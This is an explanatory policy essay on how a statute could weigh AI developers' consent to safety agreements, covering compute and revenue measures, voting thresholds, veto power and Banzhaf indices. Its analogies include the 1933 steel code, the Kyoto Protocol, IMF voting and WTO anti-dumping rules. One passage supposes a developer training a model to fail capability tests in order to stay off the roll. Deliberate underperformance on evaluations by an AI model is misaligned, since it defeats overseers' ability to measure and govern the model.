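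AI revenue is hard to isolate at Google and Meta because much of it comes through advertising, subscriptions and cloud contracts that also cover other things, and each company has wide discretion over what to count. Counting all of a company's revenue avoids this problem but includes search advertising and other businesses that an AI safety rule would hardly affect.

Revenue also bears little relation to danger. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 through price cuts and discounts, and nobody would think this made its models safer. A developer that gave away a model capable of designing a biological weapon would earn no revenue from it, and so would get no votes.

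### Users, business customers and built-in assistants

Counting users would give more weight to a firm whose models reach more people, but the firm would cast the votes. A company with a billion users could oppose an audit that most of them wanted, and those users would add weight to its opposition. The count also leaves out people who have never used a model but could be victims of an attack that a model made possible.

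ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers in March 2026, according to Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. By September, Epoch AI put OpenAI's users at around one billion. Counting subscribers instead of weekly users would reduce OpenAI's March total to about one-eighteenth of its size, and other firms' totals would shrink by different proportions.

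Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and describes its customers by what they spend. At the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, more than 1,900 had passed $1 million, and about 250 had passed $10 million. One of these customers might be a bank that has 20,000 employees using Claude and offers a Claude assistant to its five million account holders. The bank could count as one user, 20,000 or more than five million. Anthropic may not know the last two numbers, particularly if the bank buys through a cloud marketplace. Customers who bought that way accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

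Assistants built into other products push the count the other way, because a company can add millions of users by putting a button in an app that people already have. Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which helps explain how it reached a billion monthly users by May 2025. Google shows AI-written answers above its search results, so somebody looking up a train time may use its model without meaning to. In January 2026 xAI announced about 600 million monthly users, but that figure covered the social network X as well as its chatbot, Grok, and many of those people may never have used Grok.

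Lawmakers could set a common method for counting users. The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates very large online platforms, has an annex on how to count active users, including how to avoid double counting. An AI version might count people who deliberately sent a model at least one request in a given month, through any product. It would still need a rule for software agents that send requests on their own, and it couldn't count people who run downloaded copies of open-weight models.

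### Size tests as a way to draw up the roll

Measures that make poor weights may still be good enough to decide which firms belong on the roll, because a test for membership only has to put each firm on the right side of a line. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, has two such tests:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to the model.
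- A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million of gross revenue in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. xAI's total therefore includes SpaceX's revenue, but Anthropic's does not include Google's. Despite the accounting problems above, the $500 million limit gives the same result for the leading firms whether officials count partner sales in full or in part. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion, for example, was nine times the limit, and no choice of accounting method would have brought it below.

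The compute test is less reliable. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of the training compute had typically been too high.

Anthropic may well remain a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the compute threshold is enough, and saying that "most" models fall below it allows for one above. But another firm could use equally efficient methods for all its models and lead the field without meeting California's definition. The FRONTIER Act's limit has the same weakness. An official checking the developers' figures from outside would probably also have overestimated Claude's training compute, and might have listed firms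 that did not qualify.

All five developers had enough chips to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations if they had thought it worthwhile. At its chips' theoretical peak speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in about eight hours, and xAI's in about 23. Real training runs would take longer, because they use only part of this speed and developers also need their chips for other work.

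Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer may run thousands of small experiments to find a way to do the final training run with less compute, and the compute used in that run would not include those experiments. A firm's total compute can therefore remain a fair measure of its capacity even if the compute used to train any one model is not.

The limit could also be lower. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A limit that low would include leaders that train more efficiently, but also some trailing developers whose votes could defeat an agreement that most leaders support.

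### Measured capability

Officials could instead put developers on the roll based on how well their best models perform on tests, whatever the models cost to train. For example, the roll might include every firm whose best model scores within ten points of the leader on a published set of problems in programming, biology and computer security. This rule would add small companies with efficient methods and remove rich ones with mediocre models.

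Epoch AI (2026) accepts this idea in principle. Its definition of a frontier developer includes firms with fewer resources that compete globally on what their models can do, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. However, its data so far cover only the largest American developers. It also warns that the five firms with the most compute do not necessarily have the best models.

European law already allows something similar. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and how many businesses and individuals use it. Developers can contest the classification. This gives officials more discretion than a fixed compute threshold does, which is awkward if they are deciding which developers can vote and can already guess the likely result.

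Tests also depend on which model the developer hands over. The leading firms have stronger internal models than the ones they sell, so a test of public models may rank the firms wrongly. A developer that wanted to stay off the roll, perhaps to escape the agreement, could submit a weak model or train a strong one to fail the test. As Khan noted, there is also still no accepted measure of loss of control.

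Test scores would be especially hard to turn into votes. If one model solves 90% of a set of problems and another solves 80%, votes proportional to their scores would split 53 to 47. But the second model fails twice as often, so votes inversely proportional to failure rates would split 67 to 33. The test results don't show which split is right. Capability is therefore better suited to deciding which firms get a vote, after which each firm could have one vote or a weight based on something else.

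### Votes by sales in the steel code

American steelmakers voted by sales under the code of fair competition that President Roosevelt approved for their industry in August 1933. Each company that joined the code had one vote for every $500,000 of steel products it had delivered in the United States in the previous calendar year. Fractions did not count, but every member had at least one vote. A company with sales of $200 million had 400 votes, and one with sales of $300,000 had one.

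The steel industry was very unequal, and the two largest producers, United States Steel and Bethlehem Steel, together held about half of the votes. The board of the industry's trade association, the American Iron and Steel Institute, administered the code, so the large companies also had a strong position in running it day to day.

Critics attacked the result within a year. Roosevelt appointed a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow to examine how the codes affected small businesses, and in 1934 it reported that the steel code favoured the largest companies. The Federal Trade Commission objected to the code's pricing rules, which let steelmakers quote a buyer identical prices by calculating delivery charges from agreed locations. Small firms' guaranteed votes were far too few to change such a rule.

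The comparison with AI is imperfect because steelmakers used these votes to run a code that the President had already approved, whereas a representativeness threshold applies before approval. The steel code also centred on prices, which a safety agreement need not mention. Even so, the formula would be just as lopsided for AI developers. With one vote for every $500 million, OpenAI would have 100 votes and Anthropic 162 on their annualised revenue, while Google would have 805 and Meta about 400 on the revenue of the whole company. Google could outvote the other three together because of its advertising revenue.

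### A minimum of firms and a minimum of weight

A double threshold would have limited the power of the largest steelmakers, because they would also have needed the support of a minimum number of companies. The other condition, based on size, keeps a group of small firms from imposing a rule on the companies that do most of the work. Swiss labour law combines the two conditions through separate tests for employers and workers.

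Suppose an AI statute required consent from at least three of the five developers, and required those consenting to account for more than half of the compute the five use. On Epoch AI's middle estimates, only two groups of supporters would meet one condition but not the other.

| Firms in favour | Number of firms | Share of compute used | Three of five firms? | More than half of compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
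| OpenAI, Google | 2 | 54% | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, Meta, xAI | 3 | 46% | Yes | No |

The double threshold blocks both. Any other three developers would pass both tests and any other two would fail both, so the second condition would seldom change the result among these five. It would matter more if the law required two-thirds of the compute, because three firms would then be enough only if they were OpenAI, Google and either Anthropic or Meta.

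The second condition matters more when the roll is longer. If officials added seven small developers with 50,000 H100e each, those seven would be a majority of the twelve firms but hold only about 5% of the compute. In a head count, they could impose an agreement on all five leaders, such as a duty to share safety research that the seven had no means of producing themselves.

Using two measures also makes manipulation harder. A company that splits itself in two may gain a vote in the head count, but it gains no chips. One that rents extra chips gains weight but still counts as a single firm. Faking a majority would therefore require manipulating both counts, although blocking an agreement would require distorting only one. A large firm may also be able to block an agreement by itself if the required share of the weight is high enough.

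The statute would still have to deal with uncertain data. If Google's real use of compute were at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would together have slightly more than half of the total, and their agreement would pass. Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty by requiring every firm on the roll to certify its compute to an independent auditor, using one definition and one date, with penalties for false reports. A government can demand the cloud companies' invoices, whereas Epoch AI has to work from leaked memos and the power consumption of data centres.

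## Whether one dominant firm could hold a veto

If the threshold is a share *q* of the total weight and one firm holds a share *s*, the others hold 1 − *s*. The firm has a veto when 1 − *s* is less than *q*. With a threshold of two-thirds, a firm with 40% has a veto because the others hold only 60%.

| Threshold | Share that gives one firm a veto |
|---|---|
| More than half | 50% or more |
| 60% | More than 40% |
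| Two-thirds | More than 33.3% |
| 75% | More than 25% |
| 80% | More than 20% |
| 85% | More than 15% |

A high threshold makes it easier for a large firm to block an agreement alone, even if the legislature chose it to protect small firms. The largest of five firms always has at least 20% of the weight, so any threshold above 80% gives that firm a veto, whatever measure the government uses to assign weight. On the earlier estimates of compute use, no developer would have a veto at two-thirds, but OpenAI and (narrowly) Google would each have one at 75%.

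### Votes that never matter

Suppose firms A, B, C, D and E hold 45%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the weight, and the threshold is two-thirds. A has a veto, because the other four together hold only 55%. A and B together hold 70%, so they can bind C, D and E without their consent.

The Banzhaf index measures how often each firm's vote changes the result. To calculate it, one lists every group of supporters that reaches the threshold and checks which members could defeat the agreement by withdrawing alone. A firm's index is its share of all such cases.

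Ten groups of firms reach two-thirds in this example. Eight consist of A and B with any, all or none of the others, and two consist of A, C and D, with or without E. A's withdrawal would bring any of the ten below two-thirds. B's withdrawal would do so in six of its eight groups, because the other two include both C and D, which still reach two-thirds with A. C's and D's withdrawals would each do so in two groups, and E's in none. Of these 20 decisive withdrawals, A accounts for 50%, B for 30%, C and D for 10% each, and E for none.

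| Firm | Weight | Index at more than half | Index at two-thirds | Index at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 57% | 50% | 37.5% |
| B | 25% | 13% | 30% | 37.5% |
| C | 15% | 13% | 10% | 12.5% |
| D | 10% | 13% | 10% | 12.5% |
| E | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

When approval requires two-thirds of the weight, E's 5% never changes the outcome, so nobody has a reason to bargain with it. Voters with a larger share can be just as powerless. The American lawyer John Banzhaf, after whom the index is named, drew attention to this problem in the 1960s using the example of the county board of Nassau, near New York City. One town had 21 of the board's 115 votes, but those votes could not change the outcome however the other members voted.

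If the threshold is more than half, A loses its veto, because the other four firms hold 55%. Yet its index rises from 50% to 57%, since A can now pass an agreement with the help of B, C or D alone, while the others can pass one without A only if all four agree. So taking away a firm's veto may leave it as dominant as before. If the threshold is 80%, A and B each have a veto, because the firms other than A hold 55% and those other than B hold 75%.

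The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic if one developer rents chips from another or owns part of another. The weights can also change after the law passes. If A grew from 45% to 50%, it would have a veto even under a simple majority.

### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The treaty would take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The secretariat of the United Nations climate convention listed each country's share in advance. The United States had 36.1%, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Germany 7.4%.

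No country had a veto at first. Even without the United States, the others held 63.9%, more than the 55% required. But after President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, any country with a share above 8.9% could block it. Russia could, because the rest held only 46.5% without it. Japan's share was 0.4 of a percentage point too small.

One refusal can create vetoes in the five-firm example too. At a threshold of more than half, no firm starts with a veto. Once A refuses, however, B, C, D and E all have one, because they hold 55% combined and losing any one of them would leave the rest with no more than half. E, whose vote hardly mattered before, can then hold out for concessions as effectively as B.

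The number of countries backing the Protocol did not weaken Russia's position. By October 2004, 126 countries backed it, according to PBS (2004), more than twice the number it needed.

Russia used its position to bargain. The Protocol let countries offset some emissions with the carbon their managed forests absorbed, up to a limit for each country. In July 2001 negotiators set Russia's limit at about 17.6 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia asked for more, and that November the parties raised the limit to 33 million, the figure given in the UNFCCC's *Draft decision -/CP.7*.

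Russia probably won a larger concession in trade. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, interviewed fourteen people in Moscow and Washington about the decision to ratify. They conclude that President Vladimir Putin delayed partly to obtain rewards from other governments, above all the European Union's support for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). An economist at the campaign group Environmental Defense told them that his organisation, acting as a go-between, had suggested to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting that Russia raise its domestic gas prices to world levels.

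The EU agreed in May 2004 to support Russia's WTO membership. Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol that November, and it took effect the following February. Neither side acknowledged a formal exchange. Putin denied one, but said that the EU's accommodating stance would affect Russia's attitude to Kyoto "in a positive way".

Some of the delay had other causes. Putin's chief economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that economic growth would soon push Russia past its emissions limit, although most economists disagreed. The American withdrawal, which had given Russia its veto, had also reduced what Russia could expect to earn by selling unused emission rights, and so gave it a reason to seek payment elsewhere. Estimates from 2001 ranged from $4 billion to $35 billion a year, while a 2004 report put the likely income at $150 million to $2 billion.

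Russia's weight was also out of date. The Protocol counted emissions from 1990, but Russia's had fallen by an estimated 30% over the following decade as Soviet-era industry collapsed. A developer that had fallen behind could similarly keep a veto based on last year's compute or revenue.

Russia showed little enthusiasm for the treaty even after consenting to it. Its limit was so generous that it could comply without cutting emissions, and Henry and Sundstrom cite an expert who said that its 2005 plan for carrying out the treaty contained no concrete targets. Korppoo (2008) reported in *Russia and the post-2012 climate regime* that by late 2008 the government was reluctant to accept binding limits in a successor agreement. A developer that signed a safety agreement in return for a government contract might be just as indifferent to its terms.

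### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund gives each member votes mainly according to its quota, the amount it contributes. Changing the quotas takes 85% of the votes. The United States had 16.52%, according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019), so the other members together were 1.52 percentage points short and could not change the quotas without it.

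In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a plan to double the quotas, give emerging economies a larger share, and change how members choose the executive board. The last change required an amendment to the IMF's founding articles, and three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, had to accept it. The US Congress did not approve the plan until December 2015.

The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) lists 149 members, with 94.04% of the votes, that had accepted the amendment by 21 January 2016. Without the United States, the total would have been 148 members with 77.3% of the votes. That is more than the 113 members required, but less than the required share of the votes.

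Russia had delayed Kyoto while it bargained, but the IMF plan was stuck even though the US government had helped to negotiate it. The Congressional Research Service told lawmakers in *IMF Reforms* (2015) that the plan would not increase total US commitments and would only slightly reduce the US share of the votes. A veto holder can therefore block terms that would do it little harm, simply because it is slow or divided. A developer whose board could not agree on a safety rule might hold up its competitors in the same way.

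The United States can also block any attempt to end its veto, because lowering the 85% requirement would take 85% of the votes. At the World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, the American share of the votes was falling below 20% in the late 1980s, which would have ended the country's veto over amendments to the bank's articles. Members preserved the veto by raising the required majority from 80% to 85%. AI developers could not entrench a veto so firmly, because Congress could change the threshold by an ordinary law, but a leading firm that was losing ground would have a reason to lobby for a higher threshold.

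### An industry with one producer

In the 1930s, the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the only US producer of primary aluminium, meaning metal made from ore rather than scrap. Hanners (2017) recounts that Alcoa's North American monopoly had survived a federal antitrust challenge in 1911, and that five years later the company produced more than 63% of the world's supply.

The government still approved a code for the aluminium industry under the National Industrial Recovery Act, the National Recovery Administration's *Approved Code No. 470*, on 26 June 1934. Four months earlier, it had approved a separate code for firms that recovered aluminium from scrap.

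A representativeness threshold is useless for an industry with one producer. If only makers of primary aluminium are counted, support is 100% when Alcoa, the sole producer, agrees and 0% when it refuses, so a threshold of 51% works the same as one of 99%. A sole producer would also easily pass the Act's test of being "truly representative" of its trade. Only the Act's other conditions, such as the ban on codes designed to promote monopolies, could protect others from that producer.

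If the companies that rolled aluminium into sheet or cast it into parts had also voted, they could have outvoted Alcoa in a head count. But many of them bought their metal from Alcoa and also competed with its products. In 1945 a federal appeals court found that Alcoa had charged independent sheet makers so much for metal that they could barely compete with its sheet. A customer in that position may hesitate to vote against its supplier. Anthropic has a milder version of this problem because it rents much of its computing from Google.

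The list of frontier AI developers whose consent counts could also shrink to one. If the law counted only developers whose best models scored close to the leader's, and one firm pulled far enough ahead, no other firm would qualify. That firm could then decide alone whether any agreement counted as representative.

### Reasons to let the leader refuse

A rule that the leading developer rejects may fail in practice, because auditors would need help from the company's engineers and the company could move its training to another country. The rule may also achieve nothing if the leader ignores it, as in the earlier slowdown example. A government might reasonably conclude that an agreement without the leader's consent is not worth extending.

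The IMF's voting rule has a similar justification, because the Fund depends on American money. Kyoto took effect without the United States, which accounted for 36.1% of the group's 1990 emissions and was not bound by the protocol's limits. Under the weight condition, ratifying countries at least knew that most of the other large emitters would share the burden.

Extension would mostly remove this reason for a veto, because it would bind the leading developer even without its consent, whereas Kyoto could not bind the United States. The leader might still resist, since an order to delay a new model would cost it far more than complying with the automobile code cost Henry Ford.

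A veto can also protect the leader from its competitors. Suppose that under a limit on the size of training runs, A would lose 40, because only A is large enough to reach the limit, and B, C, D and E would each gain 5. The firms together would lose 20, so the limit would be a bad rule unless it made the public safer. Yet B, C, D and E would support it, and with 55% of the weight they could impose it by simple majority.

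But A could use the same veto to block a good rule. If audits cost A 5 and gained each of the others 10, the five firms together would gain a net 35, but A would still refuse unless the others compensated it. Five firms could probably negotiate a payment. The other four would then be paying the largest developer to accept a safety measure, and a firm that expected payment would have a reason to exaggerate its costs.

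Hearings and exemptions like those in labour law could protect the leading firm, A, without giving it a veto. A and its competitors would then argue about what the rule does, and A could not end the argument by declining to sign.

### Why a head count leaves the veto in place

If the law required support from three of the five firms as well as two-thirds of the weight, A and B could no longer bind the others with their combined 70% unless C, D or E joined them. E's vote could then change the outcome, and its Banzhaf index would rise from 0% to 5%. But A would keep its veto, since the other four firms would still hold only 55% of the weight.

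Any extra condition makes an agreement harder to pass, so it can create vetoes but never remove them. To remove A's veto, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold, change the weights or add a second way for an agreement to pass.

### Capping the largest firm's weight

A law could ignore any weight above a fixed limit. With a cap of 25 points, A's weight falls from 45 points to 25, and the five firms' total falls from 100 to 80. The two-thirds threshold is then 53.3 points, which B, C, D and E can reach with their combined 55. A no longer has a veto, and A and B can no longer bind the other three, because together they have only 50 points.

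The cap works only if officials recalculate the total. If the law still required two-thirds of the original 100 points, the firms together would have at most 80, and A, B and C could each block an agreement, even though the cap was meant to remove one firm's veto.

The cap must also be low enough to remove the veto. If A is capped at 30 points, the total is 85, and the four other firms' 55 points are 64.7% of it, still short of two-thirds. In this example, A loses its veto only if the cap is 27.5 points or lower. A cap fixed in advance by statute might therefore no longer prevent a veto after the firms' sizes changed. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting any firm's share of the recalculated total to one-third, which would leave the other firms with the two-thirds they need.

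Capping a firm's vote weakens its link to what the government set out to measure. If compute is a sign of danger or of the burden a firm would bear, the cap reduces the vote of the developer for which that sign is strongest. The cap also rewards splitting a company in two. If A split into halves with 22.5 points each, both would fall under the cap and together recover all 45. Counting companies under common control as one firm, as proposed earlier for a head count, would prevent this.

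### Requiring a second objector

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, normally needs the support of 55% of member states, together representing 65% of the EU's population, to pass a law. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of the population, which would otherwise be enough to block a law, but the EU's founding treaty requires at least four states to object.

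A minimum of four objectors would be too high for a group of five developers, because any two supporters could then bind the other three. A minimum of two would fit better. With a two-thirds threshold, B, C, D and E could then bind A, the only objector. A would need one ally to block an agreement, and even E would be enough, since the two hold 50% together. A might therefore offer E cheap computing in exchange for its refusal.

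Raising the minimum to three objectors creates a different problem. C, D and E could bind A and B with only 30% of the weight, because A and B are only two objectors.

New Mexico has used a second-objector rule for oil fields since 1975, in a law that resembles extension. Several companies may own drilling rights above the same underground reservoir, and they can waste oil if each drills for itself. The state can order them to operate the reservoir as one unit and divide what it produces. The order takes effect only if those who will initially pay at least 75% of the costs approve the plan in writing, along with the owners of at least 75% of the royalties and other interests that bear no costs. It then binds everyone, including owners who refused. LegalFix's *Section 70-7-8* (2019) gives two special rules for large owners:

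- An owner with 75% or more of the working interest, the share that carries the right to drill and the duty to pay costs, needs at least one other such owner to approve the plan, unless it owns the entire interest.
- An owner that would pay at least 25% but not more than 50% of the costs cannot defeat the plan alone. At least one other owner of the same kind must also disapprove or fail to approve.

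The second rule applies to Firm A, which has 45%. At New Mexico's 75% threshold, A could normally block a plan by refusing consent, but this rule would let the other four firms go ahead. If A had 51%, it would keep its veto. The first rule stops a dominant owner from imposing a plan alone but doesn't limit its power to block one. The first rule would have no effect in the five-firm example, because no firm can reach the threshold by itself.

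The law counts silence as refusal. If the owners have not approved the plan within six months, the order lapses unless officials extend the period for good cause.

New Mexico also gives dissenters some protection. The full act, published by NMOneSource, requires the terms to be "fair, reasonable and equitable". An owner that does not want to prepay its share of the costs can give up its production until the unit has recovered those costs, plus a penalty of up to 200%. The act also shields owners' agreements from the state's antitrust laws, a protection that developers planning a joint slowdown lack.

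Oil owners are easier to treat fairly than AI developers because they share one reservoir, and each owner can receive part of the output in exchange for its costs. A developer that had to delay a model would receive no comparable share of its competitors' sales. Still, the New Mexico law shows that a legislature can bind a 45% holder against its will while keeping weighted votes.

Lawmakers could combine the second-objector rule with a head count. An agreement would pass if at least three firms that together hold two-thirds of the weight supported it, or if no more than one firm objected. The table compares this with the other rules, using a two-thirds threshold throughout.

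| Rule | Can A block alone? | Can A and B bind the rest? | Banzhaf index of A, B, C, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight only | Yes | Yes | 50%, 30%, 10%, 10%, 0% |
| Weight and three of five firms | Yes | No | 43%, 24%, 14%, 14%, 5% |
| Weight capped at 25 points, total recalculated | No | No | 30%, 30%, 13%, 13%, 13% |
| Weight, with at least two objectors to block | No | Yes | 39%, 30%, 13%, 13%, 4% |
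| Weight and three of five firms, with at least two objectors to block | No | No | 33%, 25%, 17%, 17%, 8% |

Both the cap and the combined rule prevent A from blocking alone and A and B from binding everyone else. The combined rule keeps more of the difference between large and small firms and does not depend on a cap staying correct as firms grow, so it is the better choice if lawmakers want weighted votes at all. Two firms could still block together under the combined rule, and A could do so with any partner.

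### Letting the government go ahead

American farm law lets the government overrule a dominant firm's veto. Under the Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937, the Secretary of Agriculture can issue marketing orders that regulate, for example, the quality of fruit or the minimum price of milk. The orders bind handlers, the companies that buy, pack or process what farmers grow. Normally the handlers of at least half of the product must first sign an agreement, so one handler with more than half of the trade could block an order by refusing to sign.

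If the handlers refuse, the Secretary can still issue the order after finding that their refusal obstructs the purposes of the Act and that the order is the only practical way to advance the growers' interests. Two-thirds of the growers, by number or by volume, must also approve. The Supreme Court upheld a New York milk order under this Act in *United States v. Rock Royal Co-operative* (1939) and rejected the argument that the growers' vote unlawfully gave them lawmaking power.

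An AI statute could copy the part about refusal. If A rejected an agreement that the other four supported, an official would hear A's objections and decide whether the danger justified going ahead with 55% support. A's refusal would delay the rule and require the official to explain it, but would not automatically block it.

The growers' vote is harder to copy because, as with the tobacco referendum, the AI equivalent of the growers is the public. If an official could override any refusal, the firms' vote would be only advisory, and the official would in effect be regulating directly. Congress could prevent this by allowing an override only with support from at least three of the five developers. It would also need to let the courts review the official's findings, since an administration might otherwise use the power against a company it disliked.

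A single organization may also be able to dominate the growers' vote. A farm cooperative can cast a bloc vote for all its members, so a very large one may be able to block an order that the government wants to impose on the handlers. Moving the decision from one group of firms to another only helps if the second group is less concentrated.

An override would give the government a threat like the Australian commissioner's power to write her own standards. Russia could demand concessions because the other governments could not bring Kyoto into force without it. With an override in place, A would have less to gain by holding out, but only if it believed the official would act against the country's leading developer. That may be doubtful if the government also buys A's models or sees the company as essential to competing with China.

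## Counting foreign developers and open-weight releasers

All five developers in the earlier examples are American companies that an American law could bind. Moonshot AI is Chinese, and since 4 November 2026 anyone has been able to download its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and run it without Moonshot's help. A government that counts developers' consent has to decide whether to include such a firm, and how much its consent matters once other people have copies of its model.

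### Three rolls for foreign firms

Suppose five American developers agree on a safety rule and three Chinese developers refuse. The American government could exclude the Chinese firms, count all eight firms by their US revenue, or count all eight by their worldwide revenue. The table uses invented figures. The American firms together earn $90 billion in the United States and $60 billion elsewhere, and the Chinese firms together earn $10 billion in the United States and $90 billion elsewhere.

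| Roll | Support by head count | Support weighted by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| American firms only | 5 of 5 (100%) | 100% |
| All eight firms, American revenue only | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 90% |
| All eight firms, worldwide revenue | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 60% |

With a two-thirds threshold, the agreement passes on the first roll and fails on the third. On the second, it passes if votes are weighted by revenue but fails if each firm gets one vote, because a Chinese firm with a few thousand American customers then counts as much as Google. Lawmakers could require a minimum level of American sales before a firm gets a vote, but the choice of minimum might decide the result.

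A national roll suits a rule that will apply only to national firms. Counting activity within the country ties votes to the business that the government can regulate, but which firms qualify depends on the activity officials choose. A Chinese developer that serves many American customers from data centres in Singapore, for example, might qualify based on its customers but not on the chips it owns in the United States. A worldwide roll suits dangers that cross borders, since a model that helps someone design a virus is equally dangerous wherever it was trained. But it gives the most influence to foreign firms over which an American regulator has the least power.

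### Votes without duties, and duties without votes

The roll determines whose consent counts, but the law may not bind everyone on it. A Chinese developer with no American customers could vote on a rule that it would never have to follow. It might refuse on its government's instructions, or it might support the strictest terms on offer, because a rule that delayed OpenAI and Anthropic by three months would help it catch up without burdening it. Neither vote would show whether the rule was workable.

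A law can also apply to a firm that has no vote on it. The European Union's AI Act already covers developers outside the Union that place models on its market, and an American statute could similarly cover a Chinese company that sells access to American customers. If only American firms had a vote, that company would have to obey terms written by its competitors.

The White House Accord would be awkward to extend to foreign developers. It calls on all companies that train or deploy frontier models to adopt its controls, according to 新京报's *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026), but its six signatories are all American. Stan's *‘This is a start’* (2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. If those reports are right, extending the accord to Moonshot would bind the company to terms drafted by the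 head of Meta.

A rule that looks neutral can still drive foreign firms out. Suppose five American developers agreed that every model must pass an audit by an American-licensed auditor with full access to the training records. They could comply at modest cost. A Chinese firm whose government forbade it to hand over the records would have to leave the market, leaving the five with one fewer competitor. The Supreme Court objected that the 1935 coal law let some producers regulate others, and that objection fits this case well. China could also retaliate by extending an agreement among Chinese firms to American ones.

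Lawmakers could avoid both mismatches by giving a vote to every firm the rule would bind and to no others. A foreign developer with substantial American sales would then have a vote weighted by those sales. A developer with no American sales would have neither a vote nor a duty, and any danger from its models would need some other remedy.

### How trade law defines a domestic industry

Governments already count domestic producers, and leave out foreign ones, when they investigate dumping. A company dumps a product when it exports it for less than its normal price at home, and the importing country may charge an extra duty if this harms its own producers. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, usually called the Anti-Dumping Agreement, the domestic industry normally has to ask for the investigation. Article 4.1 defines that industry as all the domestic producers of the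 product, or those whose combined output is "a major proportion" of the total. Article 5.4 sets two conditions for a valid request:

- The supporters must produce more than half of the output of all the domestic producers that have taken a side.
- They must also account for at least 25% of the country's total production, including that of producers that have said nothing.

The table applies both conditions to the firms from the veto example, where A, B, C, D and E have 45%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the industry.

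| In favour | Against | Silent | Share of those taking a side | Share of the total | Valid request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | A, D, E | 62.5% | 25% | Yes |
| C | None | A, B, D, E | 100% | 15% | No |
| B, C, D | A | E | 53% | 50% | Yes |
| A | B, C, D | E | 47% | 45% | No |

Silence does not count as opposition, but the request fails if too much of the industry stays silent. The largest firm cannot block a request if enough of the others speak up. But by Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI uses 28% of the five leading developers' total compute, so under this rule it could decide for the whole industry if the other four said nothing.

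That would be a poor reason to bind Google. The threshold can be low in trade cases because the count only opens an investigation. Officials must then find evidence of dumping, of harm and of a link between them before imposing a duty. They can also start an investigation without a request in special circumstances. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected the European Union's attempt to use the same 25% to measure a "major proportion" under Article 4.1. An AI law might borrow the rule to decide which proposals an agency has to consider, but not which ones it should adopt.

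Article 4.1 also lets officials leave out domestic producers that import the product or have ties to its exporters. Two companies are tied if one controls the other, a third party controls both, or they together control a third company. There must also be grounds to suspect that the tie changes the producer's behaviour. An American subsidiary of a Chinese developer would fit this description. An American cloud company that sells access to Kimi might also be excluded, since its position resembles an importer's. The exclusion is optional, so officials have some room to choose which producers to count.

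A government can also get the roll wrong by drawing it only from companies that agree to take part. In a dispute with China over steel fasteners, the European Commission defined the domestic industry from the producers that answered its notice, which said the Commission would treat only producers willing to join a sample as cooperating. A WTO panel found this inconsistent with Article 4.1. A roll of AI developers drawn from the companies that accepted an invitation to the White House would be open to the same criticism.

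Foreign exporters have no vote under the Anti-Dumping Agreement, but they have a right to be heard. They get at least 30 days to answer questionnaires, can see non-confidential evidence, and can ask to meet the other side and rebut its case. Business users of the product can also submit information, and so can consumer organisations if the product is commonly sold in shops. An AI statute could give foreign developers the same rights without giving them a vote.

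Under the WTO's text, investigators may visit a company abroad only if the company agrees and its government does not object. If a company refuses to supply information, investigators may decide on the facts they have. For an AI model with published weights, those facts can be extensive, because officials can download the model and test it. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, examined GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai and judged that, when released, it was probably the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks, though well behind the strongest closed American models.

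The comparison with AI has an important limit, because an anti-dumping duty burdens foreign exporters rather than the domestic producers who vote on it. A safety rule would normally burden its supporters too, which makes their consent informative. If five American firms supported a rule that burdened only Chinese firms, their unanimity would show little more than a shared interest.

### The Paris Agreement and a worldwide count

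The Paris Agreement on climate change applied a double threshold worldwide. As vLex's *Paris Agreement* (2015) records, it would take effect 30 days after at least 55 parties had joined, provided they produced at least an estimated 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions. The Kyoto Protocol's emissions threshold had counted only industrial countries' emissions, so Paris gave large developing countries a say in whether the treaty took effect.

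On 21 September 2016, 31 countries joined the treaty at a single event in New York. The UN (2016) reported that this brought the total to 60 countries with more than 47.5% of emissions. That met the required number of countries but not the required share of emissions, so the treaty did not take effect until 4 November, after some larger emitters had joined.

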